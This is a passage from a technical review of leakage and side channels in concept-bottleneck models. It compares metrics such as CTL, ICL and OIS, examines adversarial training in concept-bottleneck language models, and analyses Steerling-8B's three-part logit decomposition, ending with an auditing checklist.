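where Z is the average room left above the true concepts, so that the maximum is 1. Suppose three concepts give F1 scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from the true labels, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 from the predicted ones. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.05. The positive gaps average 0.2 over the three steps, Z is 0.5, and LEAK is 0.4. Surplus accuracy would compare only the final pair, 0.75 with 0.8, and find nothing.

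Debole and colleagues applied the score to image classifiers that learn their concepts from foundation models (here, large pretrained models that handle both images and text) instead of human annotators. The tasks were to spot a red pill in computer-drawn scenes (Shapes3D), predict the gender label of celebrities from 39 other facial attributes (CelebA), and identify birds (CUB). For each task, all models used the same list of concepts.

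| Model and source of concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, expert labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Simple model, yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo, similarity scores from CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free model, similarity scores from CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM, detections from Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

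Expert labels did not prevent leakage, and no foundation model was consistently better or worse. On the faces, every model had a positive gap even with all 39 concepts, so the units must have carried information from outside the list. The individual gaps also help to locate leakage, with "big lips" and "bald" adding the most in the expert-labelled face model.

The low scores are harder to interpret. VLG-CBM scored only 0.06 on Shapes3D, but its predictions of the target were close to random, so it had little to leak. On the birds, the label-free model predicted species almost as well as the expert-labelled one (F1 of 0.68 against 0.69) with far less accurate concepts, yet its LEAK is 0.01. Debole and colleagues take such results to mean that these models leak little, but the scores may be low for another reason. With species-wide labels, a modest number of true concepts is enough to identify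 the species, so the gap can hardly be positive.

The test needs true concept labels and 2k small classifiers. Its main limitation is that the classifiers are linear. Debole and colleagues note that if one concept is mixed into another non-linearly, a linear classifier may be unable to extract it, and the measured leakage is then zero. Counting negative gaps as zero overstates leakage on small test sets, because chance variation can then only raise the average. Running the test on a model with hard concepts and independent training shows how large this effect is.

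### Scores for single units and pairs

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what a predicted concept ĉ_i and the true concept c_i each reveal about the target y:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do, for i ≠ j:

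ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

The model's overall scores average over all concepts and all pairs. The second formula must involve two different concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prints the condition for interconcept leakage as I(Ĉ_i; C_i) > I(C_i; C_i), which can never hold because nothing can carry more information about a concept than the concept itself.

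Suppose half of all cats and half of all dogs are striped, half of each are large, and size is unrelated to stripes within each species. Each true concept then gives no information about the species or the other concept. Let the decimals of both units also encode "cat" or "dog". Each unit now gives the full bit about the species, so CTL is 1. Each unit holds two bits, one for its own concept and one for the species, and the two units share only the species bit, so ICL is 0.5.

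CTL is a net figure. The chain rule gives

I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) = I(ĉ_i; y | c_i) − I(c_i; y | ĉ_i)

where the first term on the right is leakage and the second is useful information that the model lost by predicting the concept badly. A positive difference therefore proves leakage, but a zero can hide it, just as with surplus accuracy. CTL also examines one unit at a time, so it can miss a code that lies in the comparison of two scores, like the one in "fur" and "tail".

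Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities with the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger method. For each data point, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then counts how many points lie within that distance on each variable separately. The more strongly the variables are related, the more often points that are close on one are also close on the other. The method requires true labels for the concepts and the target, but no trained classifier.

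These scores are best used to compare models. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both its scores are clearly higher, or one is clearly higher and the other is about equal. If one score is higher and the other lower, they draw no conclusion. ICL values need particular care when read on their own, because the entropy of a continuous score depends on its scale and can be negative. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides the whole ICL difference by the entropies of the predicted concepts, so its figures are not interchangeable with those of Parisini and colleagues.

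### How well the scores predict interventions

Parisini and colleagues compared their scores with the effect of replacing every predicted concept with its true value. They trained a new output predictor on the true concepts and measured how much more accurate it was on them than the model's own output predictor. A large difference means that the model's output predictor depends on something the true concepts lack.

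Two models trained on coloured 3D shapes show that ordinary accuracy can miss leakage. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the target, and they differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, target accuracy did not fall for the model with λ = 0.1, but it fell by 67 percentage points for the model with λ = 0.01. The λ = 0.01 model was also leakier by both CTL and ICL.

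Across eight dataset variants, CTL's correlation with the intervention loss ranged from 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 on one version of the 3D shapes, and was 0.72 on the birds. All eight correlations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with five of eight for ICL. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so CTL is a rough guide on the skin lesion task. The models in each comparison differed mainly in λ and in whether they passed on probabilities or logits. Because a low λ both increases leakage and damages interventions, a high correlation is easier to get among these models than among models trained alike.

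To compute the older Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), researchers train a small network to predict each true concept from every other concept's unit, then compare the results with predictions from the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that OIS was clearly above zero even for models with hard concepts and varied a lot when they repeated it on the same model. They write that their own scores, CTL and ICL, systematically outperform OIS. CTL did so on all eight variants, but ICL was slightly behind OIS on three.

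One weakness of OIS is that it squares the differences, so it also counts a unit as impure when the unit reveals less about other concepts than the true concept does. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) reports that OIS ranked two image models in the wrong order, and uses the average signed difference instead. Leakage can also fall simply because the units carry less information overall. Measured by the signed difference, adding gates to a model reduced the extra information about other concepts by 0.036, but the units' ability to predict their own concepts also fell by 0.031. After adjusting for this, the benefit appeared in only three of five repetitions.

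CTL and ICL cannot detect a model that ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs, with one training run each. An energy-based model had almost no leakage (0.0017 and 0.0000, against 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a standard model) because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An auditor who ranked the four designs by leakage alone would therefore have chosen the one whose concept layer explains the least about its predictions.

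Low scores don't guarantee safe corrections either. For models with a side channel, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied two information conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for harmless leakage. They proved that correcting the concepts can do arbitrarily large damage even when one condition holds exactly and the other comes arbitrarily close to holding. Information measures describe what the units and the side channel contain, but they don't determine how the output predictor responds to a new combination of inputs, such as a corrected concept with an unchanged side channel.

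Parisini and colleagues' intervention test can miss this too, because it corrects every concept at once. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models to do well after full correction, but in 91.2 per cent of the sampled orders of correction, the model at some point performed worse than it did with no corrections. Users would rarely correct all 50 concepts, so an auditor should also test the partial corrections that users are likely to make.

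### Conditioning on the true concepts

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the leakage term, I(y; ĉ | c), without the subtraction that makes CTL a net figure. Their estimate covers all the units jointly, so it can detect a code spread across several of them.

The method trains two classifiers to predict the target, one from the true concepts alone and one from the true and predicted concepts together. For each classifier, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigns to the right answer, estimates the remaining uncertainty about the target. If this average is 1.20 bits with the true concepts alone and 0.95 bits with both, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.25 bits.

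This only works if each classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time but assigns 99 per cent probability to its answers has a large average loss, which makes the estimated uncertainty too high. Makonnen and colleagues therefore rescale each classifier's confidence on separate data before using it, a step called temperature scaling.

Even then, each classifier's loss exceeds the true uncertainty by some error, so the estimate equals the true leakage plus the first classifier's error minus the second's. A weak first classifier therefore raises the estimate, while a weak second one lowers it and can make it negative, which true leakage cannot be. The second classifier is harder to train because it has more inputs, so overfitting is a particular risk there.

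Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data in which they could control the leakage. They drew 500 or 2,500 random features for each example and used the first b of them to produce the true concepts. The remaining features went into both the predicted concepts and the target, so raising b left less to leak. They tried 30 values of b, with 50 or 200 concepts, two noise levels and between 500 and 10,000 examples, and averaged five runs for each setting.

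The estimates fell as b rose in nearly every setting. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. A simple neural network became erratic with more noise, and random forests often gave negative values or hardly responded to the amount of leakage. These checks support using the estimator to rank models. They don't show that an estimate of 0.25 bits is close to the truth, because they tested whether the estimates changed in the expected direction, not whether they matched a known number of bits.

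The predicted concepts in those tests came from a formula, not from a trained model. In a preliminary follow-up, Makonnen and colleagues trained joint soft models on artificial data. As expected, estimated leakage fell as λ rose. They did not test real data.

The same approach can test the inspection claim by replacing the target with the model's own output Ŷ and the true concepts with M, the yes-or-no values that the reader sees. One classifier predicts Ŷ from M, and the other predicts it from M and the full scores Z. This version needs only inputs to run through the model, with no true concept labels.

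Measurement is simpler still if the output is a single class and the model involves no randomness. The input then determines the output, so the entire shortfall I(Ŷ; X | M) equals H(Ŷ | M), the uncertainty about the output that remains after reading the display. One classifier is enough to estimate it. Apart from sampling error, the classifier's average loss cannot be lower than H(Ŷ | M), so a weak classifier can only overestimate the shortfall. The estimate combines leakage with any side channel, but a value near zero means both are small.

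A strong classifier may still extract more information from the display than a person would. Saralajew and colleagues used a probe to predict bird species from a joint model's concept scores, before and after rounding the scores to yes or no. When all photographs of a species shared the same concept labels, rounding reduced accuracy only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent. When each photograph had its own labels, accuracy fell from 57.2 to 52.1 per cent. In the first case, the probe kept almost all of its accuracy with only yes-or-no answers from 112 units. A person probably couldn't recognise the species from those answers, and some of the answers may depend on the species instead of on visible features.

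### Weak probes and too many dimensions

A probe is a classifier trained to extract information from a model's internal values. If it succeeds, the information is there, but if it fails, either the information is missing or the probe could not use it. A weak probe can therefore falsely reassure an auditor looking for leaked information, as a linear probe would on Lockhart and colleagues' four clusters.

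In the bird audit, Saralajew and colleagues' linear probe reached 69.0 per cent from the joint model's scores, while the model's own output predictor reached 72.6. They suggest that the model may partly depend on routes outside its concepts, or that the difference may come from how they trained the probe. The second explanation is more plausible because a standard concept bottleneck model has no such routes. When a model's own output predictor does better than a probe on the same values, the probe underestimates the information in them.

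Saralajew and colleagues also tested their probe on the full vectors of a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector. The probe reached 68.6 per cent, slightly above the model's own 67.5. This shows that the probe can read those vectors, but it doesn't show that the probe would detect a non-linear code in single scores. A more direct check is to plant a code of known size in a copy of the scores, for instance by raising one unit by 0.03 for half of the classes, and see whether the probe detects it.

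Methods that avoid probes have trouble with vectors for a different reason. Estimating mutual information requires knowing how often each combination of values occurs, and the number of combinations quickly outgrows any dataset as units are added. Even if every unit is a yes or no, 112 units have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, while the bird dataset has 11,788 photographs.

Nearest-neighbour methods have the same problem with distances. If 10,000 points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a single variable, an interval containing three of them covers 0.03 per cent of the range. With 16 variables, a cube expected to contain three points has to cover about 60 per cent of the range of each variable. The neighbours are then far apart, and the method misses fine details such as a code in the third decimal place.

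Because this bias depends on the number of dimensions, Parisini and colleagues warn against subtracting an estimate for a single true concept from one for a 16-number vector. For concept embedding models, they drop the true-concept reference and compute I(ĉ_i; y) / H(y) for each concept's vector. They then average this over the concepts and compare only models whose vectors have the same length. The average rose and fell with the models' accuracy on the target, but concept accuracy did not.

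They also computed CTL and ICL on the single probabilities that these models display to the reader. Both scores fell as concept training became stronger, which looks like an improvement, but the vectors that the output predictor receives held more information about other concepts. An auditor should therefore measure the values that go into the output predictor, even when the reader sees a simpler version.

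### When the output is text

A text classifier with a concept layer, such as Sun and colleagues', still has one correct class per input, so all of these tests can be adapted to it. The true concepts are harder to obtain than the correct classes, because an auditor who wanted human labels for that classifier's hundreds of concepts would have to commission them.

Using another model's labels as the truth is risky. Debole and colleagues compared foundation models' concept labels with experts' labels and found that quality varied greatly by task. On the birds, Grounding DINO had an average precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90. On the faces, the best labeller had only 0.69 and 0.67. If a unit detects a concept correctly where the reference label is wrong, the tests can count its correct information as leakage. If the unit and the reference share a mistake, the tests can miss it.

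Generated text also has no single target. A reply of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰ possible versions, so no dataset could show how often each one occurs. An auditor could work token by token, because the uncertainty of a whole text is the sum of the uncertainties of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The auditor would then have to decide whether M includes the prompt and the earlier tokens, which are also the model's input. If M includes all of them, I(Ŷ; X | M) is zero by definition because M contains the entire input, however badly the concept layer describes the computation. If M leaves them out, ordinary grammar and spelling count as hidden information.

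A more workable approach is to choose a property of the finished text, such as its topic or whether it recommends a medicine, and test whether the displayed concepts predict that property as well as the full activations do. This again gives a short list of possible outcomes and doesn't require knowing the true concepts, but it can find leakage only about the properties the auditor tests.

Parisini and colleagues' measure without a true-concept reference can also compare two language models on such a property, if their concept representations are the same size. It can't separate extra information from information that belongs there, since a unit labelled "sports" should reveal something about the topic. For models without concept annotations, Parisini and colleagues recommend a test on an annotated dataset, using the annotated concepts as the model's concept layer. An auditor could then measure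 a language model's leakage on one annotated task, but the result might not apply to open-ended writing.

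## Finding side channels in concept-bottleneck language models

Four units labelled with news topics can make words about sport more likely, but they can't indicate that the sentence needs a verb next, so models that generate text have side channels to carry this other information. Steerling-8B's residual restores the original hidden state exactly, because Madsen and colleagues found that dropping the residual harmed the model's capabilities.

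There is rarely any doubt that these models have a side channel. It is harder to tell whether the channel also carries the labelled concepts. If it does, the output predictor can get the concepts from it without using the labelled units.

### Separating concepts from a residual in image models

The most direct tests come from image classifiers. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) split a network's last layer into labelled units and a residual of up to 64 unlabelled ones. During training, the output predictor received the true concept labels together with the residual, so it could not learn to use information hidden in the decimals of predicted concepts. This let the experiment focus on the residual as a side channel.

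They compared an unrestricted residual with three ways of keeping concept information out of it:

- Iterative normalisation rescales the labelled and unlabelled units together during training so that they become less correlated.
- A decorrelation loss penalises the squared covariance between labelled and unlabelled units. The printed formula skips the pairing of each concept with the unlabelled unit of the same number, which may just be a slip in the notation.
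- A mutual information penalty uses a small model that learns to predict the residual from the concepts. The penalty grows with how much better it predicts the residual that belongs to an image than one from a different image.

The first two remove only linear relationships, while the third can also detect non-linear ones. The table gives accuracy on bird photographs with the usual species-wide labels, first in normal use and then after three kinds of replacement.

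| Model | Normal use | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Unrestricted residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Decorrelation loss | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Iterative normalisation | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The model with an unrestricted residual barely needed the correct concepts, since it still scored 0.75 when it received those of a different bird. Correcting concepts, the usual test in this field, would have suggested that the model relied on them, because it raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.93. Wrong concepts greatly reduced accuracy only in the model trained with the mutual information penalty. Even that model was far from separating the concepts from the residual. The species-wide concept labels are enough to identify the species,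 yet a random residual cut its accuracy to 0.44.

A separation method could also do well on this test by making the residual useless. To rule that out, Zabounidis and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 20 broad groups as the concepts. The group narrows the answer down to five classes, and the model needs the residual to choose among them. All four residual models had an accuracy of 0.60 in normal use, but they relied on the concepts to very different degrees. Given the wrong group, three of them still scored 0.59, while the one with the mutual information penalty fell to 0.08. Given the correct group, that model reached 0.83 and the others reached between 0.68 and 0.73.

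Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, turn the side channel off instead. They describe all such models with one formula, in which c stands for the concepts and z for the side channel:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z), summed over c and z

Replacing p(z | x) with p(z), the average over the training inputs, leaves the concepts as the only route from input to output. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with and without this replacement. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a margin of error, and their example gives ±2 percentage points for a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 test inputs. At 95 per cent confidence, however, the inequality gives about ±4.3 points, and a margin of ±2 points would require about 4,600 inputs.

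They also point out that a model can use the concepts a lot and still depend on the side channel. Even with a complete concept list, a model may still need the side channel. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, the concepts determine the answer, but a linear output layer can't compute it from those two concepts alone and will need the side channel.

Correcting a concept also normally leaves the residual unchanged, so the concepts can encode red wings while the residual still encodes black ones. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) model the concepts and the residual as one joint Gaussian distribution, so that a correction also shifts whatever is correlated with it. If a concept's score has variance 1 and its covariance with a residual unit is 0.5, raising the score by 2 raises the unit's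 expected value by 1. They report that with 22 of the 112 bird concepts, or 9 of the 85 animal attributes, the model is more accurate than competing designs and corrections still work. However, corrections become harder for an auditor to interpret, because the output may have changed through the residual.

### A text classifier that deletes its residual

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a residual connection only while constructing the model. Their method, CT-CBM, starts from a fine-tuned text classifier such as BERT. A small language model lists the topics of the training texts, clustering merges the topics into candidate concepts, and the method adds these to the concept layer step by step, starting with the most important. During this process, the residual connection runs from the hidden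 state straight to the class scores, where its output is added to the concept layer's. Information missing from the concept layer can then reach the class scores through the residual, which should reduce the pressure on labelled units to carry it.

The residual also serves as a gauge of how complete the list is. For each class, its importance is

|r| / (|r| + Σ |contribution of each concept|)

where r is what the residual adds to the class score. Once the average of this figure over four rounds stops falling, the method picks the round where it was lowest and removes the residual.

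The gauge can understate the residual's influence because it sums the absolute values of the concept contributions. Suppose two concepts contribute +3 and −3 and the residual contributes +1. The residual's measured importance is 1/7, or about 14 per cent, although the concepts cancel out and the residual alone determines the score. Adding more concepts that cancel each other would lower the figure further without making the concept list more complete.

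The finished classifiers used only 9 to 16 concepts and came close to the original model's accuracy on three of four datasets. On medical abstracts, the two CT-CBM versions reached 57.5 and 59.2 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for BERT, which suggests that some necessary information was still missing when the residual was removed. Removing the residual closes that side channel but doesn't rule out leakage through the labelled units, which still pass on continuous scores after joint training. A text generator can't use this solution because it always needs information beyond the labelled concepts.

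### How the generating model is built

Sun and colleagues presented their Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The generating version starts from Llama3-8B. Its hidden state goes to two layers side by side, one with k labelled units and one with u unlabelled units. The model joins the two lists of activations end to end, and a single linear layer turns all k + u numbers into a score for every token:

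token score = Σ (weight × labelled activation) + Σ (weight × unlabelled activation) + constant

One can use the two sums to calculate exactly how much each route contributed to a given token. However, Sun and colleagues don't give a value for u in the main text or the appendix, so readers can't tell whether the labelled units make up half of the final layer or a tiny fraction. Anyone with the trained weights can find u by subtracting k from the number of inputs to that layer.

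Sun and colleagues recognised that the final layer might rely too heavily on the unlabelled units and make the concepts irrelevant. They train everything at once on the sum of five terms:

1. The concept loss trains the labelled units to identify the concept.
2. The token loss trains the model to predict the next token.
3. The detection loss trains an additional linear classifier to identify the concept from the unlabelled units.
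4. The negative entropy loss trains the unlabelled units to make that classifier give every concept the same probability.
5. An elastic-net penalty keeps the weights from the labelled units to the tokens small and sparse.

The third and fourth terms work against each other. As the classifier gets better at detecting concept information, the unlabelled layer learns to remove the information the classifier detects. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

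The fifth term penalises only the weights from labelled units, which makes it easier to see which tokens a concept promotes. But because it leaves the unlabelled units' weights unpenalised, the objective would favour the side channel if there were no adversarial classifier. This follows from the formula; Sun and colleagues did not test the penalty's effect separately.

### Concepts that the model detects but hardly uses

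Sun and colleagues measured steerability by setting one labelled unit to 100 and the others to zero, then letting the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate RoBERTa classifier classified the text to check whether it belonged to the chosen class. They also measured concept accuracy, which is how often the right labelled unit is the most active one for a given text. They ran both tests with and without the adversarial classifier, and used Llama3-8B to compute the perplexity of the generated text as a sign of fluency (lower perplexity means more predictable text).

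| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, with adversary | 0.9638 | 0.9855 | 0.9439 | 0.9924 |
| Concept accuracy, without | 0.9676 | 0.9830 | 0.9418 | 0.9934 |
| Steerability, with adversary | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Steerability, without | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Perplexity, with adversary | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |
| Perplexity, without | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |

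Removing the adversary changed concept accuracy by less than half a percentage point but reduced steerability by 25 to 55 points. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes of encyclopaedia article, the labelled units identified the class 99 per cent of the time, but setting one of them to 100 produced the matching kind of text only 21 per cent of the time. Accurate concept detection therefore does not show that a model uses the concepts.

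Sun and colleagues describe steerability without the adversary as close to random generation. That is fair for SST2, a set of film reviews with two classes, where a model that ignored the concept units would score 0.50. Such a model would score about 0.07 on DBpedia and 0.25 on AG News, which has four topics. On those two datasets, the unlabelled units had greatly weakened the concepts but had not made them useless.

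The adversary doesn't guarantee steerability either. On AG News, replacing Llama3-8B with Mistral-7B gave a concept accuracy of 0.9428 but a steerability of only 0.62. Replacing it with Llama2-13B gave almost the same concept accuracy (0.9444) and a steerability of 0.90.

Their chatbot shows the difference between detecting a concept and using it. Two of its units detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and two more steer the reply towards a benign or a toxic answer. The model detected toxic requests with an accuracy of 0.9996, but a user who wants to change the answer has to set one of the reply units. A reader can't tell what the chatbot will do next just from seeing that the "harmful request" unit is highly active.

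### What a steerability score can hide

Steerability is better evidence than concept accuracy, but it shows only that a labelled unit can change the output when its activation is set to an extreme value, not what determines the output in normal use. A unit with little influence at its usual activation may still dominate the output at 100, a value that ordinary text might never produce.

The score also depends on the classifier that judges the text. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, reran the published Yelp model and got the same 0.950. They then applied the same classifier to garbled text from a model of their own and got 0.916, although a second classifier scored that text at 0.500, which is chance. The garbled text had a perplexity of 432, against 17 for text that the same model generated from the encoding of a real review. Bing and Shao attribute the high score to the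 first classifier's tendency to call damaged text positive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also recognised 83 per cent of the texts that were meant to be negative. The garbled text must have contained some cue to the requested class that only one classifier detected. Sun and colleagues' Yelp text had a perplexity of 13, so there is no sign that it was garbled, but Bing and Shao's result is a good reason to read samples and use a second classifier.

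Bing and Shao also found that a classifier can detect a requested attribute in a vector even when the generator doesn't express it in the text. In their generator, each attribute, such as sentiment or cuisine, has a vector of 32 numbers, and a small classifier identifies the attribute's value from it. They searched for vectors that these classifiers would assign to the requested values. They found such vectors, but the text matched the request only 41 to 47 per cent of the time on restaurant reviews with four attributes, where chance is about 42.5 per cent. The vectors were three to seven times further from the training data than vectors that did work. When Bing and Shao instead used a small network that predicts the average vector for a combination of attributes, accuracy on a combination absent from training rose to between 55 and 76 per cent, depending on the language model. The generator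 evidently responded to properties of the vectors that the classifiers did not check.

Those labelled vectors also leaked a lot of information beyond their labels. In one of the models, based on GPT-2 Medium, the vectors' values varied more between reviews with identical attributes (a standard deviation of 0.43) than between the averages for different combinations of attributes (0.33). The generator was trained to reproduce each review with the help of that review's own vectors, which encourages the vectors to store details of the individual review.

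### What still gets past the adversary

The adversary in Sun and colleagues' model is linear, so it can miss non-linear codes just as a linear probe can. Suppose half of the texts are about sport and half about business, and one unlabelled unit is 0 for every sports text and +1 or −1 equally often for business texts. A linear classifier trained on this unit cannot separate the topics, because the business texts lie equally on both sides of the sports texts. It gives each topic a probability of 50 per cent, which is the output that minimises the negative entropy loss.

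The final layer is also linear, but it can still use the unit because each token has its own weight. Suppose "goal" has a constant score of 3, "profit" a score of 5 times the unit's value, and "shares" a score of −5 times the unit's value. The model then writes "goal" when the unit is 0, "profit" when it is +1 and "shares" when it is −1, so the side channel determines the topic without any input from the labelled units.

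It is unknown whether the trained models contain such codes. The high steerability suggests that the labelled units largely determine the topic when set to 100. In the image experiments, however, the two linear methods left bird accuracy at about 0.60 with the wrong concepts, while the non-linear one reduced it to 0.19, so the choice of adversary can make a large difference.

The second limit is the concept list, which in these generation experiments contains only the datasets' class labels: two for film and restaurant reviews, four for news and 14 for encyclopaedia articles. Even a perfect adversary would remove only information about those classes from the unlabelled units. Other information, such as who scored a goal, whether a report is accurate or which country it blames, would still pass through units that nobody can read. The news texts have a perplexity of 18, which corresponds to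 about 4.2 bits per token, or roughly 420 bits for 100 tokens. Knowing which of the four topics a text covers supplies two of those bits. Much of the rest is randomness from sampling rather than hidden reasoning, but a reader can't use the labels to tell the two apart.

During generation, each new token also becomes part of the input for the next. The unlabelled units might cause the model to generate the word "football", which then activates the "sports" unit. The display would look the same if the "sports" unit had caused the change of topic.

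### Training targets that contain the answer

Sun and colleagues' text classifier has no unlabelled units, so every class score comes from named concepts. In this model, the true class gets into the concept layer through the training labels.

ChatGPT listed the concepts separately for each class, so each concept belongs to one class. For example, "Overpriced" is on the list for negative Yelp reviews, and "Delicious food" is on the list for positive ones. A sentence embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, then scores how similar each review is to each concept. The next step, Automatic Concept Correction, sets a score to zero unless it is positive and the concept is on the list for the review's true class.

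Take an invented negative review of a restaurant with excellent but expensive food:

| Concept | List | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious food | positive | 0.60 | 0 |
| Outstanding service | positive | 0.10 | 0 |
| Overpriced | negative | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unprofessional service | negative | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reviewer found the food delicious, but the corrected target for "Delicious food" is zero because the reviewer was unhappy overall. Even without the concept names, anyone who sees the corrected scores can identify the class by checking which list of concepts has values above zero. The targets therefore carry all the information about the class, which is one bit if positive and negative reviews are equally common. Sun and colleagues train the concept layer before the output layer, but this doesn't prevent the leakage because the concept targets already contain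 the class.

With the correction, accuracy on Yelp rises from 0.9312 to 0.9806, slightly above the 0.9778 of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The other three datasets gain between 1 and 4.4 percentage points. Sun and colleagues argue that the embedding model makes mistakes, that its scores may not match human judgement, and that the correction fixes them with almost no extra effort. Some of the scores it removes are surely mistakes. The accuracy figures are also real, because the classifier doesn't receive the true class when in use.

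Sun and colleagues did not measure leakage, so the claim that their units leak is an inference from the formula. Their training rewards the "Overpriced" unit for meaning "overpriced, in a negative review", but its label covers only "overpriced". Bhan and colleagues also list leakage as a problem that this classifier does not address.

Some of the published examples fit this reading. The five most influential concepts for one review of a Cirque du Soleil show included "Engaging podcasts", "Quick and easy setup" and "Thorough examinations". These make little sense as descriptions of a circus, but they are all praise. When Sun and colleagues switched off "Overpriced", 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model found a clear complaint about prices in 79 per cent of them. The checking model may have missed such complaints in the other 564, or the unit may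 have been encoding general dissatisfaction.

However, in one negative review, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" became dominant when "Overpriced" was turned off. The units for these positive concepts had stayed active even though their targets were zero, so the concept layer had not fully learned to separate the classes.

Human ratings can't show whether a unit encodes the class as well as its named concept. Workers rated how well each unit's name matched the five texts that activated it most, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a rival method. The texts that activate "Overpriced" most will be angry complaints about prices in either case. Mixed reviews would be more revealing, especially positive ones that mention high prices. Another useful control would be to assign the concepts to classes at random before the correction. If accuracy still rose by nearly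 as much, the gain would come from the class information and not from better concept scores.

The surplus accuracy test would miss the problem if an auditor used the corrected scores as the true concepts. Those scores identify the class every time, so no model could show a surplus over them.

### A checklist for tracing paths

The following steps apply to any model with a concept layer, though the last is mainly for text generators.

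1. Write the output as a formula, working from the code, and list everything that enters the final layer. The shapes of the weight matrices give the number of unlabelled units when the paper does not.
2. Mark every point where the input comes back in, including the prompt and any text the model has already written. Check whether a labelled unit becomes active before or after the words it is supposed to explain.
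3. Find out who or what produced the concept labels, and whether the correct answer was used at any stage.
4. For each loss term, note which parts of the model it trains. Look for penalties that apply to the labelled route only.
5. Give the labelled units the values from a different input and keep the side channel as it was. If the output hardly changes, the model doesn't need its concepts. In designs where a correction also updates the residual, hold the residual fixed for this test.
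6. Do the reverse, with the original concepts and a side channel from a different input. For generated text, compare a property such as the topic, because the exact words will nearly always change.
7. After training is finished, train a new non-linear classifier to predict the concepts from the side channel. The developers' own adversary is a poor judge, since the model learned to defeat it.
8. Repeat any steering test with activations that occur in ordinary text, score the results with at least two classifiers, and read some of the output.

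## Reading the three-part decomposition in Steerling-8B

For each token that Steerling-8B writes, a user can look up how much each concept raised or lowered that token's score. These contributions are exact because they add up to the score the model used, whereas methods that explain an ordinary model after training usually have to estimate them. But the sum also includes a residual and units that had no labels during training, so a reader may not know what most of the breakdown means, even though it is exact.

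### How the sum is built

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that fills in text in blocks of 64 tokens. At each position, its transformer layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, which an ordinary model would pass straight to the output head. Madsen and colleagues first divide it into three parts:

h = known part + discovered part + residual

The known part comes from 33,732 labelled units. Each unit has an activation between 0 and 1 and a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The known part is the sum of each unit's activation times its direction. The discovered part works the same way, with 101,196 units that received no labels in training. The residual is what is left after subtracting both parts from h.

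The output head has a row of weights W for each token, and the token's score (its logit) is the dot product of h and that row. Because this step is linear, each score splits the same way:

score = known · W + discovered · W + residual · W

The first two terms split into one contribution per concept. If "cardiac emergencies" has an activation of 0.5, and the dot product of its direction with the row for "ambulance" is 4, the concept adds 2 to the score of "ambulance".

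Madsen and colleagues pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens and then trained it on another 150 billion, a stage they call mid-training. From mid-training on, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones enter the sum, so each token has at most 160 concept contributions for a user to read.

### An exact sum that restricts nothing

The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. The output head therefore receives the same numbers it would have received without any concepts. If someone replaced all the known activations with random numbers, the residual would change to compensate and the model would write the same text, even though the known contributions would be meaningless. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the activations or their labels are right.

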